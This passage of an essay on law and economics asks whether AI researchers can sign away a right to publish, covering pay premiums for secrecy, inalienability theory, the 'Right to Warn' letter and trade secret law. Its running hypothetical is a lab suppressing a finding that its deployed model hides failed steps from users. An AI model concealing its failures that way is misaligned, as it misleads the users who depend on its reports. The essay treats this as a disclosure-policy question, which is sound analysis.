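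Suppose publishing is worth $30,000 to the scientist and $20,000 to the firm, and the scientist captures half of the firm's benefit. The open firm will then pay $20,000 less than the secretive one ($30,000 minus $10,000). A scientist at the secretive firm gets an extra $20,000 for giving up something worth $30,000, and would accept that only if they couldn't get an offer from an open firm. A premium shows that the researcher was paid something for the silence, but it may have been less than publishing was worth to them.

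### Researchers who do not mind silence

Some people would give up no salary to publish, and an average can hide this. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in hypothetical industry jobs that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. The gap between a scientist's answers is the extra pay that person would demand to accept tighter limits on publishing.

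The premiums varied widely. A significant share of the scientists cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists asked for more because they valued publishing more. Firms that want secrecy can therefore save money by hiring people who don't mind it, but they risk a weaker research staff. A firm that wants the best scientists will probably have to let them publish. The scientists were saying what they would accept with no job at stake, so they may have overstated the premiums they would need. The survey does avoid Stern's problem of having only about ten offers that barred publishing.

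The consent argument is strongest for scientists who care little about publishing. When they sign a confidentiality agreement, they give up something they hardly value, and they may collect a premium that the lab set to attract scientists who care more. If enough scientists care little, the premium could shrink to almost nothing without anyone having been exploited. A small premium is therefore poor evidence that a lab forced its terms on people.

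Scientists also want to publish for different reasons, such as advancing science, improving their career prospects or getting funding for later work. Sauermann and Roach found that these reasons predict the premium even among people who value publishing equally. Williams similarly suggests that Stern's result may arise because scientists accept lower pay now to build a public record of good papers that will help them get a better job later. Money is a natural substitute for a career benefit, but a worse one for someone who wants users to know that a model hides its mistakes.

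Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, took Stern's result as support for a theory about control over research. In their model, a scientist joins a project before knowing whether they will prefer the practical line of work, which leads to a product, or some other line. A university lets scientists choose, while a firm makes them follow the practical line and has to pay them for this in advance.

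Suppose a university pays $150,000, being forced onto an unwanted line of research would cost a scientist $100,000 in lost satisfaction, and there is a 40 percent chance that this will happen. The firm then has to offer $190,000, because 40 percent of $100,000 is $40,000. In return, it gets useful work in the cases where a free scientist would have worked on something else. The bargain is worth making whenever the expected value of that work (the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding) exceeds $100,000. It usually does when the research is close to a finished product, but often doesn't at the earliest stages. This fits frontier labs fairly well, because their research is close to products worth billions and they can afford the high salaries that tight control requires.

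The same arithmetic helps to defend confidentiality agreements, even though researchers sign them before they know what they will find. Of every ten scientists in the example, six will like the practical line anyway and keep an extra $40,000 without losing anything. The other four will lose satisfaction worth $100,000 to them and get only $40,000 in return. A defender of the agreement can say that all ten accepted a fair bet, and that people who lose a fair bet aren't entitled to cancel it. That seems right if the worst outcome is a dull year in the laboratory. It is much harder to say whether a new recruit can sensibly put a dollar value on the chance of discovering something dangerous and having to keep it secret.

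Aghion and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the size of Stern's gap, which they put at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary. The estimate comes from people "on the cusp", who were willing to consider both kinds of job, so it leaves out scientists who would refuse to work in secret at any salary. The premium is enough for the people who take it, but it may be far below what the scientists most committed to publishing would demand.

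### Pay and publishing in AI

Biologists choosing jobs in the late 1990s were in a very different position from AI researchers in 2026. The newer studies have far better data on which researchers move to industry and what happens to them, but none compares an offer that allows publishing with one that bars it.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US Census Bureau data on employers and earnings. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent by 2019. According to the University of Chicago's summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, researchers who permanently left academia went on to publish 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtain 530 percent more patents. Their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to similar people who changed jobs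 within academia.

That 63 percent reflects more than payment for not publishing, because the move also changes nearly everything else about the job, including the computing power, the choice of projects and the prospects of promotion. Some of these changes make industry more attractive and so reduce the pay a company has to offer. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar point out that staff at OpenAI can use models months ahead of anything the public has. Even where no rule stops them, researchers may publish less because they are busy building products.

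The best-paid researchers in industry can afford a lawyer to read their contracts. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that Akcigit and colleagues found had grown fivefold since 2001. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for top-1-percent pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia and from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry.

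High pay and attractive conditions can also come together, which makes the trade-off between them hard to spot. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), an analysis of nearly ten million US job adverts, examined how employers combine wages with other benefits when recruiting people with AI skills. Before generative AI, mainly large, rich companies in the S&P 500 offered both high pay and good benefits, while smaller firms more often used benefits to make up for low wages. The adverts do not cover publishing, but they suggest that comparing a rich lab with a poor one could miss a premium for silence, as Stern's pooled comparison did.

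In an essay on Schneier's site, Schneier and Nathan Sanders tell universities competing for AI talent that industry jobs allowing publication attract people at salaries roughly 20 percent lower. That is about what Stern estimated for biologists, and the essay includes no separate measurement for AI. AI labs probably do pay researchers extra for not publishing, since many of them came from a culture of open publication, but no one knows how much.

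### Two offers

Suppose Lab A offers a researcher $1,000,000 a year and bars publication, while Lab B offers $800,000 and allows it. The two jobs are otherwise identical, and the researcher values the freedom to publish at $150,000 a year. A colleague with the same two offers values it at $250,000.

| | Value of publishing | Lab A is worth | Lab B is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $150,000 | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | Lab A |
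| Colleague | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | Lab B |

Each of them ends up $50,000 better off than in the other job. If keeping the researcher's papers unpublished is worth $300,000 to Lab A, because rivals would otherwise learn from them, the lab gains $100,000 after paying the extra $200,000.

Now suppose a new law gives every researcher a right to publish that no contract can remove. Lab A has no reason to pay for silence it can't obtain, so it lowers its offer to $800,000. The job is now worth $950,000 to the researcher, $50,000 less than before, and Lab A loses its $100,000 gain. The colleague, who was going to publish anyway, gains only a second lab to choose from. The consent argument is most persuasive here, because the law costs the two parties a combined $150,000 a year to protect a right that the researcher would rather have sold.

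The researcher could hardly take Lab A's salary for a few years and then claim the right to publish as well. The extra $200,000 was payment for not publishing, and it more than covered the loss. An outsider who saw only the two offers and the choice could infer that the researcher valued publishing at no more than $200,000, but not whether the figure was $150,000 or nothing.

The offers don't reflect what publication is worth to anyone else. If the researcher at Lab A finds that the model hides its failed steps, the people relying on its work may together lose far more than $150,000 because they never hear about it. The researcher may value publishing partly out of concern for those users, but the payment for setting that concern aside still goes to the researcher. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) estimate in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that moves to top firms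 result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers each year. The people who would have read those papers got no share of whatever the researchers were paid for not writing them.

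## The case for a publication right that cannot be signed away

The researcher who took Lab A's extra $200,000 could do so only because the freedom to publish was theirs to sell. People who want a stronger publication right object to the sale itself. They can accept that the lab paid for the research and that the researcher got a good price, and still think that the right to publish certain findings is the kind of right nobody should be able to sell, just as nobody may sell a vote.

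### Three ways to protect an entitlement

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, separated two decisions that a state has to make when people's interests conflict. It has to decide who is entitled to prevail, for example a factory that wants to pollute or neighbours who want clean air, and how to protect that entitlement.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, other people may take or destroy it without permission if they pay a price that a court or other official body sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder can't sell it even to a willing buyer. The same thing can fall under all three rules in different circumstances. A property rule protects a house when a private buyer wants it, a liability rule protects it when the government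 needs the land, and its owner can't validly sell it while drunk.

In the dispute over AI research, the entitlement is control over whether a finding becomes public.

| Who controls publication | Protection | What happens to the paper on hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Property rule | It stays private unless the lab agrees to release it |
| Lab | Liability rule | The researcher may publish, but the lab gets compensation that a court sets |
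| Researcher | Property rule | The researcher may publish unless the lab has bought their silence |
| Researcher | Inalienability | The researcher may publish regardless of what they signed |

Leaving trade secret law aside, people who have signed nothing control what they say, and they may sell that control by signing a confidentiality agreement. The lab then holds the entitlement, and under terms like xAI's it can ask for an injunction, which is how courts usually enforce a property rule. So defenders of these agreements can accept that researchers start out with a right to publish. They disagree with their opponents about whether researchers may sell it.

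A liability rule looks like an obvious compromise, and Calabresi and Melamed show why one can be useful. In their example, a town of 100,000 people wants a park on land that 1,000 owners hold in equal parcels. Each citizen would pay $100 for the park, or $10 million in all, while each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. Everybody could gain from a sale, but some owners may hold out for more of the surplus, and some citizens may understate what the park is worth to them, hoping that others will pay. The town gets its park if the state sets the price and compels the sale.

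Users of an AI model are in an even worse position than these citizens, because they can't offer money for a finding they have never heard of. A liability rule would let the researcher publish the paper, but somebody would have to compensate the lab. If the researcher had to pay, only people who could afford to lose a lawsuit would benefit from the right. If the government paid, publication would resemble the compulsory purchase of land, which raises the question of whether a finding is property.

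A court would also struggle to set the price. When a landowner asks for $12,000 after the neighbours accepted $10,000, officials can't tell whether the landowner is bluffing or attached to the place. In the hidden-failures case, the court would have to decide whether to compensate the lab for losing sales that depended on customers not knowing about the failures.

### Reasons to forbid the sale

Making the right unsellable avoids the pricing problem. Other rights already work this way. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (2019) mentions that people can't sell their organs or their right not to be exposed to highly life-threatening conditions. These bans apply to rich people too, but some reasons for a ban are much weaker when the seller is rich and well informed. The test for each reason is therefore whether it applies to a researcher with savings, a good lawyer and other job offers.

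Paternalism, one of the reasons Calabresi and Melamed discuss for forbidding a sale, does not justify forbidding this one. It is the belief that other people know better than the seller what is good for the seller. They also describe "self paternalism", as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to give in to temptation. A researcher might likewise want to be unable to sell their silence, for fear of accepting a very large cheque, but that researcher can work at Lab B, which allows publishing. A law that binds every researcher must also be justified for those who don't want to be bound.

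A coordination problem may justify making the right impossible to sign away. *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector, 2006) recalls John Stuart Mill's defence of laws that limit working hours. Workers may all prefer shorter hours, but none can get them by refusing alone, so the law gives effect to their own judgement instead of overruling it. AI researchers could be in the same position if each would like everyone to publish but expects that anyone who refuses to sign away the right will lose the job to someone more willing. The argument assumes that people are rational, and it doesn't depend on their being poor. But it requires most researchers to want everyone to publish, and many of the life scientists whom Sauermann and Roach surveyed cared little about publishing.

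Harm to outsiders is a stronger reason. Suppose a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours' property loses value. The neighbours could in theory pay the owner not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the damage. Calabresi and Melamed argue that if the tax would be so high that no buyer would pay it, the state may as well forbid the sale and save the expense of calculating the tax. This reason applies even if the landowner is rich and has a lawyer, because the neighbours are harmed either way.

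The same goes for people who rely on a model that hides its failures. But this reasoning justifies a ban only where the harm clearly exceeds what the parties gain from the deal. It plausibly does when the finding is a fault that users could guard against if they knew about it. This is doubtful when the finding is a cheaper way to train models, so the argument supports a publication right that cannot be signed away only for some findings.

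Susan Rose-Ackerman, in *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), explained how bans on sale can be a second-best response to problems such as harm to third parties and poor information. A lab could therefore propose a more direct remedy, such as a legal duty to tell users about known faults. But enforcing that duty would require someone outside the lab to find out what the lab knew.

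Rose-Ackerman also distinguished bans on selling from bans on giving. The law lets people donate a kidney but not sell it. A publication right could work similarly. Researchers could choose not to publish out of loyalty or caution, but the lab could not pay them to stay silent or hold them to a promise to do so.

A publication right that cannot be sold has a practical advantage over one that researchers could sell whenever they liked. If the researcher who discovered the hidden failures could ask the lab for $5 million not to publish them, colleagues would have a motive to look for embarrassing results. Making the right unsellable would remove the prospect of such a payment. *Adjusting Alienability* (Fennell, 2009) argues that limits on sale influence what people acquire in the first place and could avoid holdout problems.

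A ban on sale also makes some people richer and others poorer, and Calabresi and Melamed warn that this may be the real motive behind a ban that its supporters defend on other grounds. Users would gain from the paper on hidden failures, but so would rival labs, which could quote it to customers without paying for the tests. Rivals' support for a publication right is therefore weak evidence that the right would serve the public.

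### Knowledge that money cannot buy

The philosopher Debra Satz has studied why some markets seem objectionable even when buyer and seller both agree to the trade. In *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, she assesses markets by how vulnerable the parties are, how much they know and control, and whether the trade does extreme harm to individuals or society. The first of these criteria, vulnerability, hardly applies to a rich researcher.

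Even with a good lawyer, a researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement can't know what they will discover. Satz gives the somewhat similar example of a woman who has never been pregnant and agrees to bear a child for someone else. The woman may understand every clause, but she can't know what it will be like to give up the baby. Satz thinks that if the outcome is very harmful, the other side can't justify enforcement merely by pointing out that the person agreed. She doesn't conclude that contracts signed without such knowledge are void, since most contracts carry some risk.

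This supports the researcher only in part. If the only problem were that researchers don't know what they are giving up, the lab could wait until the finding existed and then offer to buy the researcher's silence about it. An unsellable right would forbid that deal too, even though the researcher would know exactly what they were selling.

Satz also counts agency as weak when a trade affects people who take no part in it or who depend on others to act for them. When parents send a child to work, the child has to live with the bargain they made, and selling rainforest timber can affect later generations. Satz (2023) makes the same point about diamond sales that fund civil wars. When a lab pays a researcher to stay silent, the two of them decide what the model's users will be able to learn, and paying the researcher more doesn't give those users a say.

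The people making that decision may also bear less of the risk. *Noxious Markets* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's suggestion that a ship's captain who is sure of a place in the lifeboat may steer a riskier course. Managers at the lab who have read the unpublished paper know to check the model's work, but the lab's customers don't.

Votes are the strongest example for supporters of an unsellable right. The economist James Tobin said that a good second-year graduate student could prove that vote trading would benefit both buyers and sellers. Democracies forbid it anyway, even for rich, fully informed voters. Satz gives two explanations: a market would concentrate power among the wealthy, and voting is supposed to follow shared deliberation about the common good. A supporter of publication rights could add that citizens can't deliberate properly about AI if companies buy up the evidence.

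The comparison with votes is imperfect. Every citizen gets an equal vote for free, but a finding exists because somebody paid for the experiment. Citizens who want the evidence can also elect a government that requires labs to disclose it. Satz herself thinks regulation is often a better response to a bad market than a ban.

### A court that declines to help

An opponent may still call an unsellable right patronising. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin answered a similar complaint about the doctrine of unconscionability in a 2000 article, which Spector quotes at length. She defines a paternalist as someone who substitutes their own judgement for another person's, on matters that are properly that person's business, because they think their own judgement is better.

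Judges can refuse to enforce a contract without doing any of this. Shiffrin compares them to someone who won't buy cigarettes for a smoker because they don't want to contribute to the addiction. The smoker can still go to the shop. Similarly, judges may refuse to put the state's power behind exploitation without telling either party how to live. If a court refused a lab's request for an injunction against a paper, the lab would lose only the court's help, and the researcher could still choose to keep quiet.

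Spector objects that free and informed consent normally removes the unfairness. If nobody has exploited the researcher, a judge who enforces the contract isn't assisting in exploitation. This seems right about the researcher at Lab A, who received $200,000 for something they valued at $150,000. Spector would let a court treat a grossly one-sided term as evidence that the consent was defective. That might help a former employee who received nothing for a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, but it wouldn't help someone who made a good bargain.

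The objection fails where the people harmed never consented. Shiffrin's reason covers "harmful, exploitative, or immoral action", and an order that keeps users ignorant of a fault could be harmful even if it is fair to the researcher. A judge who refused to grant the order would not be paternalist under Shiffrin's definition, because the judge would be acting for the users and not for the researcher's good.

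Her argument still works when the seller is rich, provided that the concern is for outsiders. But it supports less than a full publication right. Shiffrin describes unconscionability as a shield and not a sword, meaning that it can defeat a claim but doesn't entitle anyone to damages. A lab that was denied an injunction could still fire the author unless another rule prevented it.

Paternalism and vulnerability give no reason to stop a rich and informed researcher from selling the right to publish. Ignorance of future findings gives a partial reason, and coordination gives one if researchers want it. Harm to outsiders is the only reason that doesn't depend on the seller, and it supports a right limited to findings that outsiders need.

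### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for something close to that limited right. Eleven were from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. It adds that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks are not yet regulated.

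The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that bar risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise these concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
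4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

These requests are fairly modest. The first principle covers only risk-related criticism, so a company could still forbid former staff to complain about its pay. The second has no exception for trade secrets, but it covers only reports to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The third lets the company keep its trade secrets, although it doesn't define them. Only the fourth could let employees disclose trade secrets to the public, but the signatories accept that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process before going public, once an adequate one exists.

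Saunders, who signed the letter, wanted the independent organisation to keep the details confidential but be credible enough to warn the public. It might announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. A warning like that about the hidden failures would protect the training recipe, but users might learn only that something was wrong, and perhaps not what to check.

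The hardest question about the fourth principle is who decides whether the process was adequate. A company can always find its own process satisfactory, but an impatient employee given the decision could go public early. The letter leaves this open. Saunders thought companies should not retaliate against employees who publicly claim that the process has failed, which mostly gives employees the benefit of the doubt.

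The signatories asked companies for promises, which are weaker than an inalienable right because a lab could adopt all four principles this year and leave them out of next year's contracts. Saunders called them "principles, not laws" and hoped that both laws and company policies would move towards them. The signatories also argued that employees are among the few people who can hold these companies accountable as long as there is no effective government oversight, so better oversight would weaken their case.

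OpenAI and Google have partly met the first two principles. OpenAI had retreated from its threat to departing staff's equity before the letter appeared. Google has changed its non-disparagement terms, but only for new DeepMind staff. On reporting channels, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* quoted OpenAI's reply that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. Neither was the independent organisation that the signatories wanted, but OpenAI's 2026 policy lets staff go directly to an outside authority.

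There has been less progress on the third and fourth principles. Under the same OpenAI policy, an employee who took a confidential safety finding to the press would risk dismissal, unless a law protected the disclosure.

### Clear rules without a fixed right

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a middle position after Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020. Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and her departure involved a disagreement over a paper she was preparing to publish. In his letter *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, Ng wrote that he had submitted papers for review, set policies for reviewing others' work, and withdrawn papers he had co-written because he thought they weren't good enough.

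This experience persuaded him that the right answer may vary with the parties involved, but he thought it was clear that companies and researchers should set expectations in advance and keep to them. Otherwise a researcher can spend a great deal of time on a paper and learn only at the end that it can't be published.

Under Ng's view, a lab may not invent a new standard after seeing a draft. Its reviewers may not accept a flattering paper with thin evidence and reject a critical one for the same weakness. The lab also may not make departing staff promise silence to keep equity they have already earned, if nobody warned them of this condition when they joined.

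But a lab could satisfy Ng by telling every recruit that managers may reject any paper for any reason. That rule is clear, and because it contains no standard, managers can hardly apply it inconsistently. Ng notes that many companies already reserve the final say in practice. A lab with such a rule could keep the paper on hidden failures private for good without either side breaking a promise.

This leaves the lab's control under a property rule and gives researchers better notice of it. With that notice, researchers could compare employers and ask for more money from the restrictive ones, which would make their consent more meaningful. If labs made their policies public, readers would also know which ones don't publish bad news about their models. Ng hoped that the AI community would agree on a fair set of rules, and that this might nudge companies towards balanced policies. But an expectation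 shared by a lab and its researcher does not protect a user who doesn't know about it.

Clear terms may not be enough if researchers have little say over them, or if a lab may attach new conditions to equity that researchers have already earned. If a lab can own a training recipe but not the fact that its model hides failures, a right to publish that fact takes less from the lab than defenders of the employer's position assume. Supporters of a right that cannot be signed away also have to show that silence harms outsiders enough to justify overriding a fair bargain, and that telling a regulator would not prevent most of that harm.

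## What an employer can own in a research finding

A confidentiality agreement binds only the person who signed it, while ownership also gives the owner claims against at least some people who never signed one. Whether a lab owns its findings therefore depends on intellectual property law, and the answer differs for the four parts of the draft on hidden failures: the general finding, the measurements, the training recipe and the researcher's opinion of the lab's response.

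### Copyright and patents

The lab owns the copyright in the draft as a work made for hire. But section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The US Supreme Court applied a similar limit to facts in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a telephone company, refused to license its listings to Feist, a directory publisher, which copied many of them anyway. The Court ruled for Feist because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and listing them alphabetically takes no originality. It also rejected the view of some lower courts that the work of gathering facts justifies protecting the collection. So paying for the measurements does not give the lab a copyright in the numbers.

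A researcher who pasted the draft into a blog post would probably infringe the lab's copyright, but could avoid this by describing the results in new words, with new charts. If copyright were the only restriction, a determined author could publish the results after perhaps a week of rewriting.

Writing the new version at home would not avoid the lab's other rights. Graves, a lawyer who has surveyed disputes over employees' creations, argues that an employee who owns the copyright in a work should defeat the employer's trade secret claim to it, because a copyright owner may publish. But he has in mind employees who, in good faith, create something unrelated to the employer's business without using its secrets, which does not describe a researcher who writes up the lab's training recipe at home.

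A patent might cover the recipe, but the lab would have to describe it well enough for other specialists to use it, and the patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. The patent would let the lab stop rivals from using the recipe, but not stop the researcher from writing about it. Nobody can patent the observation that a model conceals its mistakes.

AI companies mostly rely on trade secrets instead. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights come from a mathematical process without the human author that copyright requires. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which seldom amount to a patentable invention. A trade secret, unlike a patent, is lost when somebody publishes it, which gives labs a reason to be stricter with their staff than companies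 with patented products.

### Testing the draft against trade secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal statute of 2016, protects business, scientific and technical information if it meets these conditions:

1. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
2. People who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.
3. It has independent economic value because they do not know it.

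Most states use a similar definition, which they took from a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

The lab should meet the first condition easily, since it makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements and presumably limits access to the files. These measures show only that the lab tried to keep the information secret, and a company can do that with trivial information too.

The general finding may not meet the second condition, because customers already have access to the model. They can't see the internal records that the researcher used, but they could give the model a task that depends on a missing file and check whether it reports that the file is missing. If an afternoon of such tests would expose the fault, a court could well decide that outsiders can readily discover it. If the fault appears only in very long tasks and can be detected only from the internal logs, the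 lab has a better case. Outsiders would find the recipe much harder to work out.

Information that is merely embarrassing should fail the third condition, because a trade secret gets its value from the ignorance of competitors, not customers. Silence about the hidden failures is worth money to the lab because some customers would leave if they knew. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. If publication helps a competitor improve its own product, the owner loses the advantage that made the secret valuable. But when customers stop buying because publication reveals harmful side effects, profits fall because the product is worth less to them, and the owner has not lost a trade secret.

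A lab's lawyers could reply that the 2016 statute refers to other people who can obtain economic value from the "disclosure or use" of the information, and a rival's sales team could profit by telling customers about the hidden failures. But on that reading almost any bad news about a product would be a trade secret, because some competitor would nearly always want to spread it. The reply therefore looks weak, though the footnote in *Monsanto* doesn't rule it out, because it concerned the Constitution and not this statute.

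If an engineer at a rival lab were the only outsider to learn the recipe, and were allowed to use it but not repeat it, the recipe would still be valuable to that engineer. News that another company's model misleads its customers would be worth much less to the engineer on the same terms.

Most of the measurements, such as the share of tasks in which the model hid a failure, belong with the general finding. Some belong with the recipe. For example, a chart of how often the fault appeared at each stage of training might let a specialist guess what the lab had changed between stages. A lab can reasonably worry about this. Musser notes that outsiders can train a cheaper copy of a model just by observing its inputs and outputs, and that even a general description of how a company collects data can help people who want to tamper with the data.

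Companies also have an incentive to claim too much as a trade secret. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, has sections on diversity data and even harms as secrets. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report large price rises to the state, which publishes the reports but normally withholds trade secrets. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), an appeals court ruling on that law. Many of those claims may be sound, but an average of more than four per report suggests that labs would claim many secrets if a publication right let them label their own.

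### Knowledge of what failed

The distinction between helping competitors and putting off customers is hardest to apply to knowledge of what failed, which can do both. Suppose there are eight plausible recipes for training a model to handle long tasks, each costing $20 million to try, and exactly one produces a model that reports its failures honestly. A rival that tries them in random order will need four and a half attempts on average, so each failed recipe it hears about beforehand saves it money.

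| Failed recipes the rival knows about | Average attempts needed | Average cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | $90 million | – |
| 1 | 4 | $80 million | $10 million |
| 4 | 2.5 | $50 million | $40 million |
| 7 | 1 | $20 million | $70 million |

The lab's best argument is that a list of all seven failures identifies the recipe that works. A lab that tried those seven first has spent $140 million learning what to avoid, and the law would make little sense if it protected the eighth recipe but let anyone publish the other seven. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act supports this argument. It says that expensive research proving that a process will not work could be valuable to a competitor.

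Some definitions are narrower. The one Oregon applies to drug companies' reports covers only information that a company uses in its business and that gives its user a chance to gain an advantage over competitors. That may not cover a recipe a lab has abandoned, since the lab does not obviously "use" it.

The argument is a good reason to protect the explanation of the cause, but a much weaker one to protect the statement that the deployed model hides failed steps. A rival that reads only this statement still doesn't know which of the eight recipes to avoid, so it still spends $90 million on average.

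The lab could answer that the rival has still learned that this fault exists and is worth testing for. If the lab has already fixed its own model, competitors' ignorance gives it a real advantage, because its model reports failures and theirs may not. Until then it has no such lead, and silence mainly stops its customers from leaving. Even after a fix, the advantage would come from other companies' customers relying on faulty models, and it would be odd for a legislature to preserve that.

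Knowledge of failures also causes problems when researchers change jobs, because they can't unlearn which experiments failed and no sensible new employer would ask them to repeat those experiments. Publishing doesn't raise the same problem, because a researcher can easily leave the failed recipes out of a paper.

### What only the contract protects

The next table sets the four parts of the draft against each kind of protection.

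| Part of the draft | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret | Confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General finding | Wording only | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Measurements | Wording and original design, not the numbers | No | Only those that reveal the recipe | Yes |
| Training recipe | Wording and code | Possibly, if the lab discloses it | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion of the lab's response | Wording only | No | No | Covers the non-public facts behind it |

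The agreement covers far more information than the lab owns, but it binds fewer people than trade secret law does. If the researcher sends the recipe to a rival, trade secret law lets the lab sue the rival too, as long as the rival knew or should have known that the researcher was betraying a confidence. If the researcher tells a journalist only about the hidden failures, the lab can sue the researcher but probably has no trade secret claim against the journalist.

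Hrdy and Seaman (2024), in *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, coded 446 confidentiality agreements between employers and workers, all of which had come to light in federal trade secret lawsuits. As they report in ProMarket's *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024), the vast majority used terms broader than "trade secrets", such as "confidential". About 40 percent did not expressly exclude information that was public or generally known in the industry. Most provided for injunctions, nearly half for the payment of legal fees, and almost none had a time limit.

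Employers who end up in court may write stricter agreements than others, so these proportions may not hold for the whole economy. The agreements themselves are common. Hrdy and Seaman cite a survey of more than 33,000 people, which suggests that these agreements cover about 57 percent of US workers.

A broadly worded agreement can stop someone from working in their field. Hrdy and Seaman describe a securities trader whose agreement covered any information "used or usable in" trading securities, with no end date. To honour it, he would have had to give up trading permanently.

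Courts usually enforce confidentiality agreements, and more readily than noncompetes, which stop people from working for a competitor. Trade secret statutes typically leave these agreements in force, even in states where they displace other claims, according to ALFA International's guide for practitioners, *Negotiating the Shifting Minefield of Noncompetes, Trade Secrets, and Confidentiality*. But a growing number of judges have refused to enforce agreements that go too far beyond trade secrets. On the blog Written Description (2023), Hrdy cites *Doe v. Google* (2022), a ruling she calls "quite extreme", in which a California court found Google's agreement unenforceable because it did not make sure that employees could take their skills to new employers.

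Hrdy and Seaman propose that courts presume these agreements unenforceable where they go beyond trade secrets, rather than ban them. The employer would have to prove that the agreement is reasonably related to protecting legitimately secret information and does not work like a noncompete. A lab could not then get an injunction against disclosure of the general finding just because the finding was embarrassing.

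Hrdy and Seaman's proposal would give only limited help to a researcher who wants to publish. They are mainly concerned with people who can't change jobs or start companies, and a researcher who publishes a paper on hidden failures isn't trying to compete with anyone. A judge could accept their argument about job mobility and still enforce a promise not to publish. Federal regulators are unlikely to step in soon, either. The Federal Trade Commission announced in 2023 that its planned ban on noncompetes would extend to confidentiality agreements with the same effect. It issued a final rule on noncompetes in 2024 but has since formally abandoned it, according to *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026).

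For the general finding, then, the lab has to rely on the researcher's promise. A legislature that overrode that promise would be changing the terms of a contract, which is much more ordinary than seizing property.

### When the state has to pay for a secret

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a publication right counted as a taking, taxpayers could owe the lab money each time a researcher used the right. *Monsanto* is the leading case on how the clause applies to trade secrets.

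Monsanto had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. The company objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause, but that Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed that submitted trade secrets would stay confidential, so disclosing secrets from those years, or using them for competitors, could be a taking. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data submitted before 1972, when the law contained no such guarantee, or after 1978, when companies knew the new terms before applying, so it had no claim to compensation for that data.

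The tobacco industry did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required cigarette companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. A federal appeals court struck the law down, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons, as Musser recounts. One held that publication destroys a trade secret completely and that the state must always pay for a total loss. The other thought that this rule applied only to land, but found that the law also failed a test based on the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

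The cigarette companies, unlike the pesticide makers who applied after 1978, had developed their formulas and kept them secret before the law existed, a difference that matters for AI labs.

The drug industry tried the same argument against Oregon's price-reporting law, which lets the state publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. In *Stolfi*, the appeals court rejected the claim in August 2025. It declined to treat publication as an automatic taking and found that none of the factors in the more flexible test supported the drugmakers. Koh, who wrote the opinion, noted that Oregon had never disclosed any information that a manufacturer claimed as a trade secret, so the court was judging the law in the abstract. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the free speech claim but agreed on the trade secret claim. Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception,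 so he thought drugmakers could not reasonably expect absolute protection.

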